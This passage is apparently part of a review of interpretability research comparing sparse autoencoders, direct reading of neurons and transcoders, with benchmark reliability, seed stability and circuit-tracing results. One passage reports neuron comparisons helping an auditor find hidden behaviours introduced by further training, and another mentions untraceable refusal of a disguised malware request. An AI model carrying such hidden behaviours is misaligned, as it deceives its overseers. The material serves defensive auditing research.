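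Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed best but detected features poorly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, these autoencoders explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well, apparently because they had learned to exploit the overlap between directions. This supports Bricken and colleagues' concern about powerful encoders, though Choi and colleagues' search method recovered features very well on simpler data.

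The ranking of the types is not settled. Korznikov and colleagues trained four types on the same benchmark, with their own settings and a slightly different measure of recovery. TopK did best and Matryoshka worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't include plain TopK, and they modified Matryoshka training to reduce dead latents. A single ranking on artificial data is therefore a poor reason to choose one type over another.

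### How reliable the benchmarks are

Chanin tested six of SAEBench's measures in three ways. First, he ran each measure five times on the same public dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random choices within the test. From the spread of the scores, he calculated how much two autoencoders' scores must differ for a single run of each to give a reliable comparison.

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
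|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The random-control experiment used the version of the probing test that has few datasets. Its main result, a gap of 0.03 between trained and frozen autoencoders, is about as large as the noise in a single comparison, although averaging over three runs reduces that noise.

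The last two measures in the table delete latents. For spurious correlation removal, researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as a set in which every doctor is male, then delete the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. For targeted probe perturbation, they train a classifier for each of several classes, such as professions, then delete the latents that most affect one classifier and check whether its accuracy falls more than that of the others.

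Chanin then applied the measures to autoencoders at different stages of training. With 500 latents deleted, scores on both deletion measures fell as training went on, as if an untrained autoencoder were better. He also trained four slightly different Matryoshka autoencoders three times each. Only 7 of 34 scores could be used to distinguish the four versions confidently, and four of those were basic reconstruction measures. On several of the others, a different version scored best in each of the three training runs. Someone who trained each version once could easily report an improvement that was due to luck.

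The last test used SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. Chanin scored 35 trained autoencoders and an artificial perfect one. Sparse probing agreed reasonably well with true quality, with rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 for features common enough for the autoencoder to cover. Targeted probe perturbation had a correlation of about zero at its standard setting. Spurious correlation removal had a correlation of 0.65 at its standard setting but ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Its correlation was −0.64 with 500 deleted latents.

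Chanin recommends abandoning both deletion measures and considers probing with 113 datasets the most reliable of the six measures. He couldn't check RAVEL or automated interpretability against known features, since both require real language. RAVEL's scores have little random variation, but a broken autoencoder can score well on it, so this consistency doesn't make it valid.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

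Researchers can also test this without a benchmark by training the same autoencoder twice, changing only the random seed that sets its starting weights, and comparing the two dictionaries. If the latents are the model's features, both runs should find the same ones.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared TopK autoencoders trained on the output of an MLP block in Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 latents. They paired the latents one to one to maximize total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. By this test, 42% of latents were shared. For an MLP block in Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%. Larger dictionaries shared fewer latents, while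 longer training and an L1 penalty increased the overlap.

After nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary still appeared in no other dictionary. Some of these latents had convincing descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 for detection. A single run therefore misses interpretable latents that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

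Results for the residual stream can be more favourable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2. They compared only decoder directions, which is a looser test. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable latents tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation. Removing them damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their lower activity.

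An unstable latent can still reflect something real. If several features lie in one plane, two autoencoders may both find the plane but represent it with different pairs of axes. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents together occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run. They then built artificial data in which 80 features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 shared a plane. Latents for the 80 unrelated features reappeared almost every time, but those for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Shared planes may not explain every unstable latent in a real model. About 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens, so more training does not fully solve the problem.

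Stability also distinguished a trained model from a random one better than automated interpretability did. When the researchers replaced GPT-2 with a copy with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but many latents could still get high interpretability scores. A good description can therefore come from patterns in the text alone, even if the language model has learned nothing.

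### What consistency can prove

ConSDL, the search-based method that Choi and colleagues developed for consistency, also penalizes latents that are active on the same input and have very similar directions. On artificial data, it recovered nearly all the features in each of the 16 settings they tried, including some where ordinary autoencoders failed.

They then tested it on two language models and two vision models, with three dictionary sizes and three values of L0. The average cosine similarity between matched decoder directions from different seeds was 0.84, and the average correlation between the activations of matched latents was 0.78. Choi and colleagues report that these are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the average of six other methods. They are 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best other method on each measure. The method therefore improved the consistency of latents' activations much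 more than the consistency of their directions.

Greater consistency is evidence that a method finds real features. If runs with different starting points arrive at the same direction, that direction must come from the activations rather than the starting points. In the artificial data, consistency between seeds also correlated with recovery of the true features across methods and settings, at 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for activations.

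But runs with different seeds can all make the same mistake, because the loss itself favours absorption, and it favours mixed features when L0 is too low. Comparisons between runs can also be misleading. On Pythia-160M, a version of ConSDL without the similarity penalty had slightly more consistent directions than the full method (0.84 against 0.81), but 3,191 of its 12,288 latents were duplicates. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had started every dictionary in the first Gemma Scope from the same seed, so similarities between those dictionaries may partly reflect their shared starting point.

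Two features with matching directions can still have different effects on the model's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting the share of matched pairs in which removing either feature changes the output in the same way. In the vision model it studied, this share rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

### Checks for a careful user

No single test settles whether a latent belongs to the model, but several together can expose the common errors:

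- Put the reconstructions into the model and report the rise in prediction error next to the explained variance, using the kind of text that the study is about.
- Look for the concept in the error x − x̂. If a simple classifier can find it there, the latents have missed at least part of it.
- Train the three frozen controls on the same data and compare them with the real autoencoder on each measure separately. This roughly quadruples the cost of training, so it is most practical for small dictionaries.
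- Train several seeds and check whether the latent reappears. Compare when the matched latents are active and what happens when they are removed, as well as their directions.
- Repeat each measurement, and ignore differences between autoencoders that are no larger than the differences between repeats.

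## Comparing the method with reading neurons directly

A language model computes with its neurons, the hidden units of its MLP blocks, on every token. Researchers disagree about whether an autoencoder's latents are also part of the model. The case for training a separate dictionary therefore depends partly on neurons being hard to read. The evidence for this looked strong in 2023, but several studies from 2026 have weakened it.

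### The evidence from 2023

Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe latents from the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, and scored each description by how well GPT-3.5 could predict the latent's activity from it. They did the same for random directions, for the stream's own coordinates, and for directions from two standard statistical methods. The latents scored much higher than these alternatives in the early layers. By layer 4, they scored about the same as directions from the better of the two statistical methods, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage. Even in layer 1, the scores were modest, with the first five latents ranging from −0.11 to 0.57, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

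The main experiment didn't include neurons, though people sometimes cite this result as a comparison with them. Its "default basis" was the coordinates of the residual stream. There is no reason to expect these coordinates to be meaningful, and they scored no better than random directions. The researchers tested MLP neurons in an appendix. Many latents were easier to interpret than the neurons, but many others were dead. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to describe.

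Bricken and colleagues compared latents with the 512 MLP neurons of their one-layer model. One of the researchers rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because many neurons appear to have a single meaning if one looks only at their strongest examples. He rated each unit on how specific his explanation was and whether it fitted both the activating text and the unit's effect on the output. The median rating out of 14 was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he couldn't form any hypothesis.

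The gap between latents and neurons was smaller in an automated test. Claude read a description of a latent or neuron and predicted which tokens that unit made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Circuits are small sets of units that account for a behaviour. According to Arora and colleagues, later studies of circuits often compared latents with another baseline, the coordinates of the MLP output, which the block produces by mixing its neurons together. The table shows what each comparison counted as a neuron.

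| Comparison | What served as the "neurons" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, main test | Residual-stream coordinates | Latents scored higher, except near the end of the model |
| Cunningham and colleagues, appendix | MLP neurons | Many latents scored higher, but many were dead |
| Bricken and colleagues | The 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer model | Latents scored much higher |
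| Earlier circuit studies | MLP output coordinates | Latents gave much smaller circuits |

Only Bricken and colleagues' result is strong evidence against reading neurons directly, and it comes from a one-layer model much smaller than current models, which have hundreds of thousands of neurons or more.

### A circuit for verb agreement

Arora and colleagues repeated a standard circuit experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with the actual neurons. The task is to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". In harder versions, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The experiment had four steps:

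1. Take 300 pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural.
2. Estimate how much each neuron contributes to the difference between the scores of the two verb forms.
3. Keep the neurons with the largest contributions and set all the others to their average activation.
4. Test the result on 40 new pairs, then do the reverse by averaging out only the chosen neurons.

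Suppose the full model scores "are" 4 points above "is", and this lead falls to 0 when every neuron is set to its average. If the chosen neurons alone give a lead of 3.8, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.95. If setting only those neurons to their averages leaves a lead of 0.2, its completeness is 0.05. A good circuit has a faithfulness close to 1 and a completeness close to 0.

The researchers first estimated the contributions with integrated gradients. This method moves a unit's activation in ten steps from its value in one sentence to its value in the other and averages the gradient over those steps. With these estimates, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than circuits made of latents.

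A different method, RelP, closed the remaining gap and needs only one backward pass. RelP replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result on the current input. Llama's nonlinearity, SiLU, multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. At an input of about −1.28, the factor is 0.22 and the output is −0.28. SiLU's curve is flat there, so the ordinary gradient is zero and the unit seems to have no effect. RelP holds the factor at 0.22, so it still attributes an effect to the unit.

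With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons was enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. It was about as small as the circuits of latents from the Llama Scope autoencoders. Neuron circuits were also small when the researchers chose the neurons without paired sentences, which matters because most behaviours don't come with neat pairs. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

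However, the task is narrow, and the test narrows it further because the averages come from sentences of the same kind. They preserve what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next, so the 200 neurons only have to supply the difference between singular and plural. The attention blocks also keep running, so the neurons aren't the whole mechanism. The comparison with latents is only of the number of units, so it doesn't show that the neurons are equally easy to understand.

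In a second experiment, the researchers examined what the neurons mean. They asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a question from an earlier Anthropic study that used transcoders. They found 257 neurons with large contributions and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as in the Anthropic study, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capitals of other states. A single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions.

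This is good evidence that some neurons have clear roles in the model's reasoning. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, partly because of their descriptions, so the rest of the 257 may be much harder to read. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Whether the same neurons recur

A circuit is more useful if it describes a task in general rather than just one example. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five models with 229,376 to 350,208 neurons each. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they defined the circuit as the 10% of neurons that contributed most. They then counted how many of these neurons were also in the circuits of at least half of the other examples.

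Only about 4% of the selected neurons were shared. Selecting whole MLP blocks and attention heads instead raised the figure to 78% or 89%, depending on the method for estimating contributions. Removing a task's shared neurons still lowered accuracy on that task by 27 to 29 percentage points more than removing other tasks' shared neurons did. With blocks and heads, this difference was at most about 5 points, because different tasks depend on many of the same ones.

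These results are compatible with the 200 neurons for verb agreement. In a model with 229,376 neurons, each example's circuit has about 23,000 neurons, and 4% of those is roughly 900. A small group of neurons can therefore be important throughout a task even though most of the contributing neurons differ from one example to the next.

Using latents doesn't solve this problem. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of latents were only slightly more consistent from one example to the next than circuits made of neurons, and about as specific to their task. The choice of estimation method also mattered. For the same task, the two methods' neuron circuits shared only 16% of their combined neurons.

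### Reading neurons in a large model

In a broader study published by the company Goodfire in November 2026, Tigges and colleagues examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer of such a model consists of many small blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them.

Neurons in most current models, including this one, are more complicated than ReLU units. The block computes two numbers for each neuron, passes one through SiLU, and multiplies the result by the other. If the SiLU output is 2, the neuron's activation is 6 when the other number is 3 and −6 when it is −3. The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream. A strongly negative activation can therefore matter as much as a strongly positive one, and the two may have different meanings. Researchers call them the neuron's two poles.

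Tigges and colleagues first tested how many activations the model needs. On each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero throughout the model. The model's prediction error, or loss, rose by only 2.9%. If the loss started at 2, the typical probability of the correct next token would fall by about 6%.

They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that was far more important than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. This way of counting differs from the older one, which is based only on whether the texts that activate a neuron look similar.

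AI agents also wrote descriptions of the neurons. A model that read a description could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. New text written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. In another test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage they considered repairable.

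The 95% figure is the weakest of these results because even a description that is too broad can easily do well on random text. The 73% figure is more informative because its test requires predicting the neuron's activity token by token and measures the effect on the model.

The results also apply mainly to strong activations. According to Tigges and colleagues, neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their range. Bricken and colleagues gave neurons low ratings partly because their ratings included weaker activations, so the two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. If weak activations hardly affect the model, giving them less attention is reasonable, but this depends on whether the 92.2% figure is reliable.

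### The same test on more models

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the test to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The post, on the forum LessWrong, reports how many neurons each model has to keep on a token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. The table gives the results for ordinary models, which don't have experts.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
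|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number someone would have to read on each token still rose.

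The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons is about 4,600 per layer. An autoencoder at each layer might have 100 latents active on a token, for a total of 6,200. That is far fewer than the number of neurons, but the latents also lose more information. Replacing several layers at once with ordinary reconstructions, as Poduval and colleagues did in Gemma-2-9B, raises the loss by many times more than 2.9%.

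inneratom-ai also raises two problems with the original figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. If we count its neurons, their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together brings this down to 12%, so the model still needs only a small share of them.

The other problem is that a neuron may look selective because of the tokens it receives. If the model sends mostly legal text to one expert, that expert's neurons will respond to legal text even if they do little to distinguish it from other text. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens into clusters made the neurons look almost as selective as routing the tokens to experts did. Nobody has yet reported this check for the model in the Goodfire study, where the choice of expert depends much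 less on which token it is.

### Was superposition a misdiagnosis?

Cammarata, a co-author of the Goodfire study, goes further in an essay from October 2026. He helped find some of the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons, and now thinks that he and others misread them. He argues that most mixtures of concepts in a neuron have understandable causes, whereas superposition would make them largely arbitrary.

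Cammarata's most detailed evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image-recognition network with the neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. When researchers first studied the network, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same. By his count, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, but he didn't find that they mixed unrelated ones.

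This seriously challenges superposition as an explanation for InceptionV1. If a shortage of neurons had caused the confusion, changing the architecture without changing the network's size shouldn't have removed it, and shrinking the network should have made it worse.

Cammarata proposes that the remaining mixtures come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's meaning branches out during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then learned "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its examples had nothing in common. In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. He warns that these numbers depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job.

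*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that one researcher called the essay the most important AI paper of the year. But Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that people still understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. Hilton's objection could hold even if Cammarata is right about neurons, because people could know what each part responds to without knowing how the parts work together.

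Another question is when two concepts count as unrelated. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata now thinks that the cat and car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. A comment on the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes a similar point about entropy, a measure of disorder in physics. Someone who had never heard of entropy might see an entropy gauge rise in several different situations, such as when two gases mix, and conclude that the gauge was polysemantic. But a resourceful reader can find something in common between almost any two things, so an explanation like the V shape is convincing only if it also predicts new cases, such as a response to V shapes that aren't part of a cat or a car.

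testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, responds to both Goodfire publications by returning to the purpose of this research. Researchers want to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, so it matters which prompts they test. A neuron with one clear job on ordinary text may behave differently on text that nobody has tried. The same is true of latents.

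Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons still responded to several unrelated things. And readable neurons wouldn't rule out superposition in the residual stream. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, and each adds its own vector to a stream with 5,376 dimensions. Even if every neuron had a single function, their vectors would have to overlap. Cammarata's argument therefore weakens the case for autoencoders trained on neurons much more than the case for those trained on the residual stream.

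### What neurons add to the output

Most of this evidence concerns what activates a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about John the Evangelist. The two subjects have little else in common, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model toward outputting "John". An automated description of when the neuron is active didn't mention the name.

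In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't show that each neuron has a single function, because a neuron could still do different things on different occasions. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it easier to compare neurons in different parts of the model.

Facts were spread over many neurons. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing a large number of them, although these neurons generally represented related concepts. A researcher can therefore read how the model recalls a fact, but probably won't find one neuron that stores it.

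### Using neurons for discovery

The main practical advantage of neurons is that they need no training, whereas training dictionaries for every layer of a large model takes a lot of compute. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error, so a block's neurons together account for everything the block adds, apart from any constant vector. And they are the same for everyone who studies the model, whereas two autoencoders trained with different random seeds can have quite different latents.

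Reading neurons directly makes it easier to study how a model changes. Arora and colleagues point out that researchers can't easily apply a learned dictionary throughout a model's training without extra computation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in further-trained models with the same neuron in the original model. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that the further training had introduced.

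They also selected neurons to detect harmful text and to steer models, without labelled examples. For detection, the neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on examples. For steering, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

Describing all the neurons is expensive, however. Each neuron has two poles, so the 1.3 million neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model need about 2.7 million descriptions. If each cost as much as an agent's tested description of a latent, the total would be between $16,000 and $350,000. Describing a dictionary of 256,000 latents for one middle layer would cost about a tenth as much. Some of this work only has to be done once per model. Researchers at Transluce, where Arora works, have already published descriptions of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They generated 20 candidates per neuron and kept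 the best.

The methods differ more in coverage. An autoencoder trained on the residual stream at one layer can find a concept written by any earlier block. Someone who reads neurons has to look through every layer, and may find only pieces of the concept in each. Neurons also don't directly show what attention blocks write. If attention copies information about "Alice" to a later "she", that information is in the stream, but it shows up in neurons only if a later MLP block responds to it. RelP can trace contributions through attention, but it treats the attention pattern as fixed, so it doesn't explain why the model attends to particular tokens.

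For these reasons, a residual-stream autoencoder is still a better starting point for finding which concepts are present in a text when researchers don't know what to look for. Neurons are better suited to explaining how the model's MLP blocks produce a particular answer. Arora and colleagues recommend comparing every new dictionary-learning method with neurons, which would show whether the extra training is worthwhile. Researchers can also use both, by finding an interesting latent in the stream and then checking which earlier neurons add to its direction.

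## Comparing the method with transcoders

Neurons show how an MLP block computes its output, but thousands of them may matter on a single token. A transcoder is meant to describe the same computation with far fewer units.

### Two objectives

A residual-stream autoencoder receives a vector x and has to return x. A transcoder receives the vector x that enters an MLP block and has to return the block's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, gave the idea its first thorough test. Their transcoder computes its latents z and its output TC(x) with the same formulas as a ReLU autoencoder, and only the target in the loss is different:

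loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

Newer activation functions such as TopK and JumpReLU work for transcoders too.

A transcoder predicts a block's output from the block's input, so its latents mean something different from an autoencoder's. In an autoencoder, a latent's encoder row and decoder direction both describe the same vector. In a transcoder, the encoder row describes what the latent responds to in the block's input, and the decoder direction describes what it adds to the block's output. A transcoder also needs no latents for information the block ignores, whereas a residual-stream autoencoder has to reconstruct everything in the stream.

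The table includes autoencoders trained on MLP outputs because most published comparisons use them.

| Tool | What it reads | What it has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream autoencoder | The stream at one layer | The same vector |
| MLP-output autoencoder | One MLP block's output | The same vector |
| Transcoder | One MLP block's input | That block's output |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The stream at every layer | Every MLP block's output |

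### Tracing a computation

Suppose one autoencoder has a latent for Polish surnames just before an MLP block, and another has a latent for surnames just after it. We might want to know whether the first latent generally activates the second, but thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, lie between them.

The strength of a latent's connection to a neuron can depend on the text. Suppose a neuron's value is ReLU(p + q − 1), where p is the activation of the Polish-surname latent and q is that of another latent. Raising p from 0 to 1 has no effect on the neuron when q is 0, but raises its value from 0 to 1 when q is 1. Researchers can measure the connection on one text with ablation or gradients, but Dunefsky and colleagues point out that they can't tell from this whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether Polish surnames sometimes have none.

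Transcoders avoid this problem by replacing the neurons. A latent in one layer's transcoder contributes the following amount to the pre-activation of a latent in a later layer's transcoder on the same token:

contribution = activation of the earlier latent × (its decoder direction · the later latent's encoder row)

The activation depends on the text, but the dot product is fixed once training ends. If the dot product is 0.4, an activation of 3 contributes 1.2 and an activation of 0.5 contributes 0.2. Researchers can repeat the calculation backwards from latent to latent, keeping only the largest contributions at each step, until they reach the input tokens.

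The fixed part can be informative without example texts. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder row of one GPT-2 small latent by the starting vector of every token. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests the latent responds to European surnames, mostly Polish ones.

The formula covers only direct connections on one token. Attention also carries information between tokens, by amounts that depend on the text. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) handles this by fixing the attention pattern and the normalization factors at their values on the text being studied. All the connections between latents are then linear, and researchers can draw them as a diagram called an attribution graph.

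Attribution graphs therefore miss the same information about attention as RelP. In one of the researchers' examples, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The graph shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally" because that name appeared earlier, but not how attention found it. On a multiple-choice question, the graph likewise doesn't show how the model recognised the correct option.

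The fixed connections can also mislead, because two latents can have overlapping directions but no meaningful relationship. Ameisen and colleagues found many of the connections hard to interpret because of this interference, so for most of their case studies they traced individual texts instead of relying on the weights alone.

### Skip transcoders

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a second path from input to output:

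output = W_dec z + W_skip x + b_dec

W_skip is a d × d matrix trained with the other weights. While the same 32 latents are active, an ordinary transcoder's output can vary in at most 32 directions, a limit that an MLP block doesn't have. If part of the block's behaviour is close to linear, W_skip can reproduce that part, so the latents can be used for the rest.

The drawback is that W_skip isn't sparse. It mixes all the coordinates of the input, so no labelled latents describe what passes through it. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose left interpreting this matrix to later work. McDougall and colleagues found that skip connections also improved reconstruction in Gemma 3.

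### Cross-layer transcoders

A model often strengthens the same feature over several layers, so a separate transcoder for each layer may have a latent for it each time. Ameisen and colleagues addressed this with the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads the stream at one layer but has a separate decoder direction for that layer's MLP block and for every later one. The predicted output of the block at layer i is

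ŷ(i) = D(1→i) z(1) + D(2→i) z(2) + … + D(i→i) z(i)

Here z(j) holds the activations of the latents that read layer j, and D(j→i) is the decoder matrix from layer j to layer i.

For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for the counterpart of Copenhagen, the graph built with per-layer transcoders contained a path of seven Copenhagen latents in a row. The cross-layer version replaced them all with latents at layer 1. In an example about capitals, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. In another example, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the input tokens with the cross-layer transcoder, compared with 37% with per-layer ones. The rest came from reconstruction errors.

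Those errors are large if nothing corrects them. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents. The most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original model predicted with high confidence. When building an attribution graph, the researchers therefore add the missing part of each block's output back as an unexplained "error node". When they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a disguised request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace why the model refused.

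A shorter path may also be wrong. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph left this out. If the model does work this way, the cross-layer graph describes a different mechanism. To test the graphs more generally, the researchers changed some activations and compared the effects in the original model with those that the cross-layer transcoder predicted. One layer later, the actual and predicted effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers.

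### Tests against autoencoders

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose trained transcoders and autoencoders on the same MLP blocks, using TopK and 8 billion tokens of text. They used fuzzing to score the descriptions of about 500 latents of each kind. They also put each tool's output into the model and measured how much the model's prediction error, or loss, rose. The table gives the results with 32 active latents.

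| Model | Tool | Fuzzing score | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Autoencoder | 74.6% | 1.10% |
| | Transcoder | 85.4% | 1.23% |
| | Skip transcoder | 86.4% | 0.73% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 77.2% | 1.50% |
| | Skip transcoder | 85.7% | 1.00% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Autoencoder | 80.5% | 1.60% |
| | Skip transcoder | 84.6% | 0.53% |

In the Pythia rows, changing the objective accounts for nearly all of the improvement in fuzzing. The lower loss comes from the skip connection, since the ordinary transcoder damaged the model's predictions slightly more than the autoencoder did. The lower loss is therefore weaker evidence for the latents, because nobody has interpreted the skip connection.

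The Gemma baseline also looks weak. At four layers, the autoencoders reproduced only 17 to 22% of the variation in the MLP output, compared with 67 to 82% for the skip transcoders. An autoencoder receives the vector it has to reproduce, so such low figures suggest that these were poorly trained or had too few active latents. The gap was much smaller in the other two models.

Neither method was clearly better on the other tests. Sparse probing gave similar results overall, although the autoencoders scored 1 to 4 percentage points higher at the three Gemma layers where both were tested. Absorption, in which a narrow latent replaces a broad one on some inputs, was about as common in both, but the measurements were noisy. The researchers hadn't expected transcoders to reduce absorption, since they are trained under the same pressure towards sparsity.

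*DifFRACT* (2026) reports a similar comparison for FLUX.1[schnell], an image-generation model. With the same number of active latents, transcoders reconstructed MLP outputs as accurately as autoencoders or modestly better in all six settings.

### A model with known units

None of these tests shows whether the latents match the model's own units. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a language model that lets researchers check this directly. Each of its MLP blocks has 8,192 neurons and keeps only the eight most active on each token, so the block's output is exactly a sum of eight known directions, one per active neuron. The neurons are also easy to describe, with an automated interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for those in an ordinary model of the same quality.

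The researchers trained an autoencoder and a transcoder on the middle layer, giving each 8,192 latents with eight active at a time. For each model, they found the decoder direction closest to each neuron's output direction and averaged the cosine similarities. The average was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. Choosing 8,192 directions at random would give about 0.24, so the autoencoder had learned something about the neurons' output directions, but much less than the transcoder.

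Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina argue that this result comes from a weakness in the autoencoder's objective. Although the autoencoder could have learned the correct dictionary, it receives the vector it has to reconstruct, so it can reach a low error with directions that are convenient for reconstruction but that the model doesn't use. A transcoder's task seems harder because it also has to predict the output from the input, but this requirement rules out many of those solutions.

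The argument is plausible because the model has 8,192 directions in a 256-dimensional space, so many different sets of eight directions can add up to nearly the same output vector. The input vector contains extra evidence about which neurons were active, and only the transcoder receives it.

The transcoder still did better when the researchers changed the number of active latents to 4 or 16, and when they used BatchTopK or Matryoshka training. With four active latents, the scores were 0.661 and 0.378. With these changes, the transcoder no longer had exactly the same activation rule as the block it was imitating.

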